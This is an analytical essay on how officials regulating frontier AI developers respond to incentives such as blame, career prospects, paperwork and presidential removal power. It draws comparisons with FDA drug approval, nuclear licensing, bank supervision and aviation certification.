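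Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, thought examiners spent too much time on paperwork. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve released supervisory operating principles, in which it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to be distracted by processes and documentation that don't threaten a bank's safety. It also told them to reserve formal findings for problems that could materially affect a bank's finances. Two other federal bank regulators had proposed similar limits in October as binding regulations, which would give examiners less freedom than principles do.

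The new approach follows the logic of the multitask argument, because it stops rewarding examiners for long lists of minor findings. But a flawed procedure is sometimes the first sign of financial danger. Silicon Valley Bank's emergency plans were weak long before it ran short of cash. If examiners have to show that a weakness is material, they may again wait for more proof. Barr warned in November 2025 that weaker supervision could leave examiners unable to act until it was too late. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision division's staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. A smaller staff will have to set priorities, but it will also have less time to investigate problems that don't yet show up in a bank's accounts.

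A reviewer of AI developers can't wait for an equivalent of financial losses, because a developer's sloppy records of who can copy its model may be the only warning before a theft. The instruction to put material risk first would still make sense if it covered weaknesses that could lead to severe harm, even if they haven't caused any damage yet.

### Faster nuclear licensing

Officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission would be blamed for an accident, but hardly anyone used to blame them when a safe reactor went unbuilt. The commission also bills applicants by the hour, so a longer review doesn't strain its budget. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that nuclear quality requirements account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel in nuclear plants.

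Congress tried to change these incentives with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear power, and it lowered fees for companies developing advanced reactors. An executive order of May 2025 added deadlines, including a maximum of 18 months for a decision on a new reactor, and required the commission to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it could charge. The order also gave the commission 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations.

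Reviews have become faster. In December 2025, the commission's staff completed the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 first scheduled, and the commission approved construction in March 2026. But the order can't explain all of the improvement. The commission approved NuScale's reactor design ahead of schedule six days after the president signed the order, so the staff had done nearly all of that work beforehand.

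These results show only that the commission can decide more quickly. It will take years of operation to show whether its reviewers missed anything, and even a badly reviewed plant would be unlikely to have a serious accident in that time. The reforms may have replaced one visible target (a complete file) with another (a decision on time). The FDA's experience suggests watching what happens in the last few weeks of reviews.

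Faster licensing may also do less for construction than its supporters hope. The last two reactors to enter service in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 but didn't start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024.

### The dispute over procedure

The law professor Nicholas Bagley argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American lawyers rely far too much on procedure to make agencies legitimate and protect them from capture. Bagley thinks people also judge a government by whether it is capable and prompt, so procedures that stop an agency from solving problems can make it less legitimate. Procedures may also encourage capture, because companies can afford to submit long comments and bring lawsuits while most citizens can't. And each additional step protects existing policy, because it slows an agency only when the agency tries to act. Bagley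 would keep some procedure, but he wants its defenders to show what each requirement achieves.

Environmental review illustrates his complaint. US agencies must assess the effects of major projects before approving them, and O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report that put the average time for a full assessment at 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. That figure doesn't measure how much damage the assessments prevented, so it can't establish that they took too long, though it does show how large their benefits would have to be to justify the delay.

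The strongest case for procedure comes from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) starts from the problem that legislators can't watch every official and may find it hard to reverse an agency's decision. If the agency has to announce its plans, hear comments and explain itself, the people affected can alert legislators before the decision is made. McCubbins and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz had earlier compared this to a fire alarm, which lets legislators respond to a call for help instead of sending out regular patrols.

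Legislators can also use procedure to favour an outcome without deciding each case. A manufacturer has to prove that its drug is safe and effective, so an official who is unsure can refuse it. If the agency had to prove that the drug was dangerous, an official who was unsure would have to allow it on the market.

Bagley's point about well-organized interests fits this theory, in which legislators design procedures partly to help their supporters. The results can still disappoint those supporters. Deadlines for drug reviews are one such procedure, and the FDA responded by deciding on time. But Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the resulting safety problems hurt patient groups, which had supported faster reviews, and perhaps drug companies too.

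Much therefore depends on who can raise an alarm. A frontier developer knows when officials are delaying its model and can complain the same day, but the future victims of an attack that uses the model don't know they will be victims. Rival companies and campaigners could speak up for them, but only if they know what the government tests and finds. In September 2026, the terms of the White House's testing framework were still secret.

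Some procedures would inform outsiders without slowing reviewers much. An agency could publish its testing terms and a summary of each review, leaving out details that would help an attacker. By contrast, requiring a long justification for halting a release but not for approving one would add to the pressure towards false approval that lawsuits already create. Bagley's test is useful for judging such requirements for AI, by comparing what each would reveal, and to whom, with the time it would take.

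### When developers follow their own plans

Laws that make a developer write and follow a safety framework can shift effort inside the company towards paperwork. Suppose a developer could promise either to have outside experts attack each model for 200 hours before release or to carry out "appropriate external testing". The first promise protects the public better, but the developer breaks it if the experts stop after 190 hours, whereas the second is almost impossible to break. If the law penalizes only departures from the framework, the company's lawyers have good reason to recommend the vaguer promise.

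The company's staff face the multitask problem as well. A compliance officer can show that colleagues completed every step in the framework, but an engineer who delays a launch to investigate a strange result costs the company money and may have nothing to show for the delay.

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman thinks that companies can easily co-opt rules about the process of automated decision-making, and that regulators should audit the substance instead. *Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes a similar pattern in employment law. American employers responded to vague bans on discrimination by creating policies and complaint procedures, and judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

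But plans can also change what a company does. Several US states required factories to study ways to use or release fewer toxic chemicals and to write a plan, but usually not to carry it out. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) compared factories in states with and without such laws. The laws reduced reported releases by nearly 30 percent, but the effect lasted only about six years. Managers probably found cheap improvements while writing the plans and then ran out of them. A developer might likewise find easy safety measures while drafting its first framework, but expensive ones, such as postponing a profitable release, would still need outside pressure.

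### Whether automation would help

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to do much of the work of complying with AI laws. These systems could write transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. They could also attack other models to find their weaknesses, run safety tests and strengthen cybersecurity. Automation would help less with physical security, tests that need human participants or a required six-month wait.

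O'Keefe and Frazier propose an *automatability trigger*, under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, a bill would penalize the unauthorized export of models that could substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each. The system could wrongly flag at most 1 percent of harmless models and miss at most 1 percent of dangerous ones. These figures are only illustrations. Small companies would no longer need a team of biologists to comply. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models could arrive before the automated test does, making the regulation too late.

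An agency would also struggle to show that the test met the standard. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, the agency would have to run it on about 300 such models and find that it caught every one. Nobody has 300 independently developed models that can help a novice make a pathogen, and building them would be dangerous. The agency would have to use harmless substitutes and hope that the results applied to dangerous models.

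Automation could shift attention back to results, depending on which work it takes over. If an AI system writes the reports, the reviewer in the earlier example could spend all four days following up odd results. But a developer might cut its compliance staff instead, and an agency might demand more reports once they take less work to produce. Officials would also learn less from the reports. When writing a convincing 200-page assessment required weeks of studying a model, the document was some evidence that someone had studied it. A language model can produce a similar document in minutes, even when little study has been done.

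Automated attacks on a model are more promising because they search for the danger itself, but a developer could learn to pass the automated tests without removing the danger. O'Keefe and Frazier would let regulators presume that a firm properly using an approved system is complying with the law, unless the firm misled or manipulated the system. Officials would have to detect such manipulation, which they couldn't do from the system's own reports. They could submit models with planted flaws to the system without warning the developer, and have their own evaluators retest a random sample of the models it passed.

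## How do officials' careers affect what they approve?

An official with good tests, enough time and no paperwork can still make the wrong decision to protect their career. If an approved model causes a disaster, people will want to know who approved it. If an official refuses a model that would have been safe, hardly anyone finds out, because the benefits never appear. But a developer can also make refusal risky for the official's career by complaining to people who have power over the official.

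### Blame for approving and blame for refusing

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model would benefit society by 20 but might cause a harm of 1,000. If an official approves the release and the harm happens, the official loses 50 through dismissal and disgrace. Refusing leads to unpleasant meetings with the developer, a loss of only 0.2. If the risk of harm is 1 percent, the expected harm is 10, so society can expect a net gain of 10 from the release. But the official refuses, because approving carries an expected loss of 0.5, which is more than 0.2.

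Now suppose the developer complains to the president, which raises the official's loss from refusing to approve the release to 2. At a risk of 3 percent, the expected harm is 30, so the release has an expected net loss to society of 10. The official still approves it, because the official expects to lose 1.5 by approving and 2 by refusing.

Society should accept a release if the probability of harm is less than the benefit of the release divided by the size of the harm. An official instead compares that probability with what they would personally lose by refusing, divided by what they would lose if blamed for the harm, and accepts the release if the probability is lower.

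| Situation | Highest risk society should accept | Highest risk the official accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs the official 0.2 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Refusing costs the official 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Refusing costs 2, and the official has a one-in-five chance of taking the blame for a harm | 2% | 20% |
| Refusing costs 0.2, and the harm would be 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

An official may well escape blame for harm from an AI model they approved. The harm may come years after the release, after the official has left, and investigators may disagree about whether the model, its safeguards or a careless customer was at fault.

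The same official can be too cautious about ordinary harms and too bold about extreme ones. An official can lose their job only once, so their loss stays at 50 however large the harm is. An official who refuses any model with a risk above 0.4 percent will seem timid to developers, but will approve one with a 0.1 percent chance of a harm of 100,000, which gives society an expected net loss of 80. Many officials would also care about the harm itself, which would bring their limit closer to society's.

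### What caution costs in drug regulation

Economists have argued for decades about whether fear of blame makes the FDA too cautious. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, so in this case withholding approval advanced an official's career. That year Congress also required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's decisions.

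In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what this law cost patients. The number of drugs introduced with a new chemical formula fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. A statistical model that had been accurate for the earlier period predicted about 41 a year for the later one, so he blamed the law for the whole decline. A comparison with Britain, which had not passed the same law, gives his conclusion some support. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

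Peltzman thought the 1962 law hurt patients because the drugs it kept off the market were not mostly useless. If doctors had been falling for exaggerated claims before the law, sales of the older drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but sales generally held up. Expert committees that chose drugs for public programmes in Illinois and California were also no more likely to pick drugs introduced after the law. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

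One of his own comparisons was more favorable to the law. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. He argued that even the earlier waste was small compared with the value of the drugs patients had lost.

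Peltzman measured the cost of the whole law, including the expensive trials it required, so his estimate doesn't show how much of the decline came from officials' fear of blame. He also conceded that his method did not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which he covered in a companion study that he said made the law look worse. Frontier AI regulators worry mainly about unusually harmful products, so his central estimate has little bearing on their work. Delay can also do extreme harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study in the same tradition, finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

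In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA is cautious because its influence depends on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and politicians. It can approve a delayed drug later, but it can't reverse an approval without publicly admitting a mistake. Waiting therefore protects its reputation until someone makes the delay embarrassing. In 2002 Carpenter reported that the agency approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthier patient organizations and more press coverage. AIDS activists protested at its headquarters in 1988, and by 1992 it had created a faster route for drugs against life-threatening diseases. On this account, how quickly the same officials approve a product can depend on who is following the decision.

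Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that the right degree of caution also varies between diseases. A drug trial usually has to meet a standard that an ineffective drug would pass at most 2.5 percent of the time. Isakov and his coauthors used data on how much harm each disease does to find the standard that minimizes the total expected harm from false approvals and false refusals. In a working-paper version, the best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no existing therapy, and stricter than 2.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

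A simple example shows why a threshold as loose as 27.9 percent can be reasonable. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and a trial with the 2.5 percent threshold misses 20 percent of the ones that work. If the agency loosened the threshold to 25 percent, the same trial would pass ten times as many useless drugs but miss only about 2 percent of the good ones. The looser threshold is better if missing a good drug does more than 1.25 times as much damage as approving a useless one.

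By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could accept weaker evidence of safety for a small improvement to a chatbot than for a model that can design viruses. But it could not yet calculate the right thresholds, because nobody knows how often a test for a rare AI danger misses it, whereas the error rates of a drug trial are known.

### Officials who avoid complaints

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), the economist Clare Leaver models an official who wants to look competent and whose mistakes come to light only if the affected firm complains. Firms complain, or "squawk", about wrong decisions that hurt them but not about those that benefit them, so the official can hide mistakes by being generous to firms.

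Imagine a reviewer who thinks a model is 70 percent likely to be dangerous. If the reviewer blocks it, there is a 30 percent chance that the decision is wrong and the developer will prove it. If the reviewer approves it and the danger is hard to trace, the developer has no reason to mention the danger. A reviewer who cares only about looking competent will therefore approve the model.

Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. Commissioners with shorter terms, who would sooner need reappointment or another job, started fewer price reviews, and households paid more. Customers could at least notice the higher prices on their monthly bills. The public would find it much harder to notice that a reviewer had been lenient about a model's biological risks.

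Pressure can also come from people who want more regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating developers as entities, imagines working for the agency that California's SB 1047 would have created to watch for catastrophic risks. If no catastrophe seems near, the staff have little to do but still want to prove their value. Meanwhile, parents begin to replace public schools with AI tutors, and teachers' unions press legislators to act. The staff can't regulate schools, but they can re-examine whether the model behind the tutors meets the statute's vague safety standard. The legislators may reward them with more staff and wider powers.

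Ball's story is hypothetical, and a reader of his essay objected that having no agency could lead to worse laws after the first scandal. The story still illustrates a real problem with vague standards, because an official can use them for purposes the legislature never intended. It also illustrates how career incentives can push officials in different directions. Officials lean towards whoever can most help or hurt their careers, which might be a union at the state level and a developer with friends in the White House at the federal level.

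### Officials who hope for a job in industry

Many regulators later work for the firms they regulated or for those firms' lawyers. This could lead them to go easy on future employers. It could also make them tougher, because an employer may want to hire someone who has shown skill, and a tough official has more chances to show it.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, compared these explanations for lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported the results of an early draft, which covered 336 lawyers in civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive. For example, they were more likely to name chief executives as defendants or refer cases for criminal prosecution.

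Critics doubted that this settled the matter. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, questioned the study's measures of career incentives and enforcement strength, and thought its limitations too great for meaningful conclusions. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, told The New York Times that the study covered only lawyers involved in litigation, while his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached that stage. A study of lawsuits also leaves out officials who quietly drop investigations. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, reviewed the research as a whole and called it inconclusive.

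Officials may also adopt an industry's outlook without bargaining for a job there. An article in ProMarket tracked the careers of the SEC's 2015 enforcement lawyers and found none who had left to bring traditional lawsuits on behalf of shareholders. It suggests this may reflect "cultural capture", in which officials come to see the world as the industry's lawyers do.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, used published CVs to track people moving between bank regulators and private employers. More people left for the private sector when the economy boomed. But departures also rose, though by less than arrivals, when regulators were taking more enforcement action, which does not fit the idea that officials simply trade leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought "regulatory schooling" fitted better, meaning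 that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules. This creates another bias, because an official who plans to sell that knowledge gains from making the rules complicated.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They also granted more patents to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting, and the extra patents appeared to be of lower quality. The researchers could study many similar decisions by the same examiners, a large advantage over a few hundred lawsuits.

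The interests of future employers can explain these differences. A law firm that defends companies earns more when the SEC is aggressive, and it can see how well a government lawyer performs in court. A firm that applies for patents benefits directly from each patent an examiner grants it, and few outsiders look at any single decision. An AI reviewer has both kinds of incentive. Developers hire people who can break models, so finding a striking flaw would help a reviewer get hired, but recommending that a developer delay its most valuable product would help much less. Career hopes could therefore lead AI officials to test models rigorously but be lenient in approving them, which is a reason to have different people do the testing and make the final decision.

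### Cooling-off periods and higher pay

Governments commonly respond with a *cooling-off period*, during which former officials may not do certain work. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in 2013, he could not represent its clients before the commission for a year. The Project On Government Oversight pointed out that he could still advise them behind the scenes. Such a ban stops former officials from openly using old friendships, but it does little about leniency before the move, because officials can still take the job afterward.

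US law is stricter with the senior examiners of large banks, who must wait a year before they accept any pay from a bank they examined. This reduces the value of pleasing a particular bank, while leaving the examiner free to work for thousands of others. An AI reviewer would have fewer alternatives under the same rule, since someone who had tested models from all five leading US developers would be barred from nearly all jobs in frontier AI.

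Officials care about limits on the jobs they can take after leaving government. Many US restrictions apply only above a certain salary, and Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022) that federal salaries bunched just below that level. Some regulators apparently accepted lower pay to avoid the restrictions. If so, the restrictions will also lead some specialists to refuse government jobs. A researcher who could earn $400,000 a year in industry would give up $400,000 by taking a two-year government post at $200,000 a year. A year without work afterwards could double that loss.

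Governments could pay former officials during the waiting year or raise officials' salaries, but developers pay much more. In 2025 the maximum salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200, while developers' advertisements for research engineers often listed more than $300,000 before shares. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000. Shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than the salary, so even a generous government would not match the total.

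Higher pay would still help to recruit and keep people, and Wills's worry that capture is worst where the pay gap is widest suggests that it would also make a later job less attractive. But paying 30 testers an extra $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year, 60 percent of the US center's $10 million budget. Higher pay also wouldn't correct the imbalance of blame, because a better-paid official loses more from dismissal whether the cause is a disaster or a developer's complaint. If both losses double, the highest risk that the official will accept stays the same.

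### Who staffs the AI institutes

Government AI safety institutes recruited heavily from developers because few other people knew how to test frontier models. In 2024 the US institute appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its work on AI safety. Britain's chose Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved in the other direction, leaving in February 2025 and joining Anthropic soon afterwards. Such moves show that officials can reasonably expect offers from the companies whose models they test, but not that anyone was lenient. The US institute also had no power to approve anything.

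Recruiting someone from a developer brings expertise but can raise doubts about loyalty. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department replaced him before he had finished the formalities of joining, saying it had decided to move in a different direction. It appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

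Fall resigned in July, after three months. MeriTalk counted this as the center's second change of leadership in that time. Arvind Raman took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Raman, a former dean of engineering, had become head of the center's parent institute three weeks earlier, on 30 June (ANSI, 2026).

Short tenures make several of the earlier problems worse. A director who stays for three months will probably be gone when a model causes harm, so they have less reason to fear blame. Until new leaders have learned the subject, they also depend on what developers and their own staff tell them. Leaver's results suggest that officials who must soon seek reappointment or another job will be more eager to avoid complaints. Civil servants below the director may stay much longer and keep the expertise, but they can see how little security the top job offers.

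### When the president can dismiss the regulator

Legislatures have often tried to protect regulators by giving them fixed terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Its statute let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of any of the failings listed in the statute.

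In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will the officials who use it on the president's behalf. It regarded the FTC's powers to issue binding regulations, decide cases against companies and sue them as executive. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected FTC commissioners since 1935.

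An AI commission that licensed models or fined developers would use the same powers. Congress could still give its members seven-year terms, but a president could dismiss them as soon as they halted a release. In the blame example, this makes refusing riskier for the official whenever the president wants the model released. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect dozens of existing commissions. The ruling changes little for the US center, whose directors never had for-cause removal protection because they work inside an ordinary department.

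On the same day, however, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. Governors have fourteen-year terms, and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". President Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court ruled that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify dismissing her.

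The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history. It saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the early republic had deliberately kept at a distance from politicians. Economists usually defend central bank independence on the grounds that a president may want low interest rates before an election even if they cause inflation afterwards. The same argument applies to an AI model that brings jobs and prestige now and danger later. But an AI regulator has no such historical predecessor, so the economic argument probably won't help it in court.

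The distinction between the two decisions may not last. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Justice Barrett saw "serious tension" between the rulings, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule.

The Court defended its general rule by arguing that voters know whom to blame when the president controls every regulator, and that agencies free of the president tend to become more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. This argument has some merit, since a president who fears a disaster can dismiss officials who approve models carelessly, while a commission that nobody can dismiss could ignore the public for years. But voters can punish a president only for harm they see before they vote. If a risky release brings benefits before the next election and causes harm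 afterwards, the president's incentives have the same flaw as the official's.

Congress still has ways to limit the president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. If an AI commission needed four votes out of five to halt a model, two members chosen for their loyalty to the president could prevent it. Requiring four votes to release a model that the commission's own testers had found dangerous would instead let two sceptical members stop the release. Under either rule, the president could dismiss members over their votes, although the Senate could refuse to confirm replacements. Precise rules would also help, because a new official can't as easily pretend that a model passed a test it failed, but someone would still have to enforce them.

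The Court also left room for bodies that don't use executive power, possibly including those that only investigate and inform. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of an institute from dismissal if the institute only tested models and reported to Congress. No court has ruled on such a body for AI. Its head could announce that a model was dangerous without fear of dismissal, but an official whom the president can dismiss would still decide whether to stop the release.

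## Should frontier models be approved like drugs or supervised like banks?

An official who can stop a release needs to know which releases to stop. Drug regulators require a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Bank supervisors monitor banks continuously and intervene when something concerns them. Scholars have proposed each approach for frontier AI. The two approaches fail in different ways when officials learn too little about a model.

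### Required tests and a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A government can have the first power without the second. For example, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report certain test results but did not make a model's release depend on them.

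Each power strengthens the other. A drug company follows the FDA's instructions on how to run a trial because it needs the results to get its drug approved. It also runs more trials than it would on its own, because the agency demands stronger evidence. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they will soon submit another application, which gives them a good reason not to cheat on the current one. The same should be true of frontier developers, whose models go out of date even faster than drugs.

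The definition leaves open which step needs permission. In the preliminary essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) had in mind the sale of a new product. The later definition could also cover a large training run or the use of a model inside the company that built it. If a law required permission only for sales, a developer could use an unapproved model internally for as long as it liked.

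### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval regulation workable in medicine and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. The regulator has to be able to define the product, measure its risks, see who is developing it and enforce a ban on unapproved use. The paper takes no position on whether approval regulation is good for medicine.

A drug is easy to define because every tablet contains the same molecule. Lawmakers usually try to define a frontier model by the amount of computing power used to train it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly such a definition can fail. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which improved on earlier models mainly by working through a problem at length before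 answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also perform better with more time to think, so an approved model can become more capable when a customer pays for longer answers.

Models also change after approval. The developer may train a model further to fix a flaw, and customers may connect it to software that lets it browse the web or run experiments. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the risk, and that other companies making them often know less about the model than its developer does. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so that the manufacturer can update its software within agreed limits without applying again. An AI regulator could do the same for a developer's own updates. This would help little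 if the developer had published the model's weights, because anyone could then retrain a copy.

Regulators can partly observe the development of both drugs and AI models. Drug companies can't easily hide a trial, because they have to register the drug and recruit patients through hospitals. Officials could probably find large training runs too, because they need huge data centres. A developer's internal use of a model is much harder to see. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but engineers can start using a model the day its training ends, and a thief can copy it.

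A ban is easiest to enforce against a few large companies that expect to seek approval again. It is harder to enforce if falling costs let many small companies build dangerous models, or if developers move to countries with weaker laws. Even the FDA loses some of its leverage after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises.

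Risk is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. Drug regulators know from long experience that a new medicine may damage the liver, and they have standard measurements and statistics for it. With AI, officials may be able to list a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be dangers no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the failure of financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis to include a severe enough fall in house prices.

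Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for drug-style approval of AI may not exist yet, but do not claim that they never will. Under its 1906 law, the US government could only remove bad drugs from the market. It gained the power to review new drugs in advance in the 1930s, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter's essay adds that AI policies may be easier to reverse than policies elsewhere, which would make experiments less risky. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe.

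### Certifying a model like an aircraft

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more optimistic. Cole Salvador proposes a federal agency that would certify models in much the same way as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The process would start well before release:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations reports this to the agency.
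2. Before training, it describes the model, its security measures and how capable it expects the model to be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts decides whether training may begin.
3. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against its forecasts. If the model turns out far more capable than expected, the board can demand better security or pause the training. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release and on tests to show that the model meets them.
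4. After training, the developer runs the tests and explains why the results are good enough. Officials have full access to the model and repeat some of the tests, without saying in advance which ones.
5. The approval states where and how the developer may use the model. After release, officials inspect the company, collect reports of incidents and can withdraw the approval.

The forecasts are the most original part of the scheme. A developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because it risks a pause if it predicts too little progress and has to pay for security it doesn't need if it predicts too much. Officials could also take repeated errors as a warning that the developer doesn't understand what it is building, even if they couldn't yet say which capabilities were dangerous.

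The list of requirements combines rules with discretion. Aviation law contains thousands of precise requirements, such as a minimum climb gradient of 1.2 percent for a twin-engine aircraft once it is 400 feet up. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. For AI, Salvador thinks the early lists may have to rely more on principles because regulators lack experience. Officials could then block a model without having a fixed test for that decision.

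To support the comparison, Salvador cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which he says had only two deaths since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified partly through checks delegated to Boeing's own staff. Salvador himself uses the 737 MAX as a warning about companies that mislead regulators. The aviation rules also developed out of decades of accidents, and an AI agency would have to write its rules without that history.

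He is fairly cautious about the scheme himself. He grades twelve obstacles to it and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation can't succeed without much more work on them. The deep ones include writing a complete list of requirements, finding tests that show a model meets each one, and preventing secret internal use. He considers secret training a much smaller problem, but he based that judgement partly on a duty to report large computing clusters under the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress would have to create a new reporting duty.

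Salvador would protect and reward employees who report internal use. The Volkswagen emissions fraud came to light when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software. But employees can report only what they know about and recognize as a violation. If a few engineers use a copied model for a week, most of their colleagues may never hear of it.

Salvador therefore agrees with Carpenter and Ezell on most of the difficulties. They differ mainly on whether to design the full regime now. Salvador wants agencies and companies to improve the tests first so that an approval regime could work later, while Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter rules, such as reporting duties, to show whether approval is workable.

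### Supervising the company

Wills thinks supervisors with inside information and discretion could start by passing on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. They could also monitor how the company's staff used AI in their own work. This is supervision's clearest advantage over approval before release, because officials could ask about internal use without waiting for an application.

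Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three demanding conditions for giving officials so much discretion: supervision can achieve the objective, no other approach can, and the objective matters more than the dangers of discretion. Wills believes frontier AI meets all three. His case against fixed rules is strong because the technology changes quickly and the risks are uncertain. Lawsuits after the event are also a weak remedy for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company responsible.

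It is harder to show that supervision itself would work. If nobody can tell from tests whether a model is dangerous, a supervisor can't either. Wills would have to answer that supervisors can use other evidence, such as internal messages, near misses and the doubts of the company's engineers. That is plausible when staff at a careless company know about a problem, but not when the developer has also missed the danger.

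Wills also lists drugs, aviation and nuclear power among the fields that use supervision. Supervision and approval therefore overlap, since drug regulators inspect factories as well as reading applications, and Wills's supervisors could delay a release. The practical difference is that a supervisor has to act to stop a release, whereas an approver only has to withhold permission.

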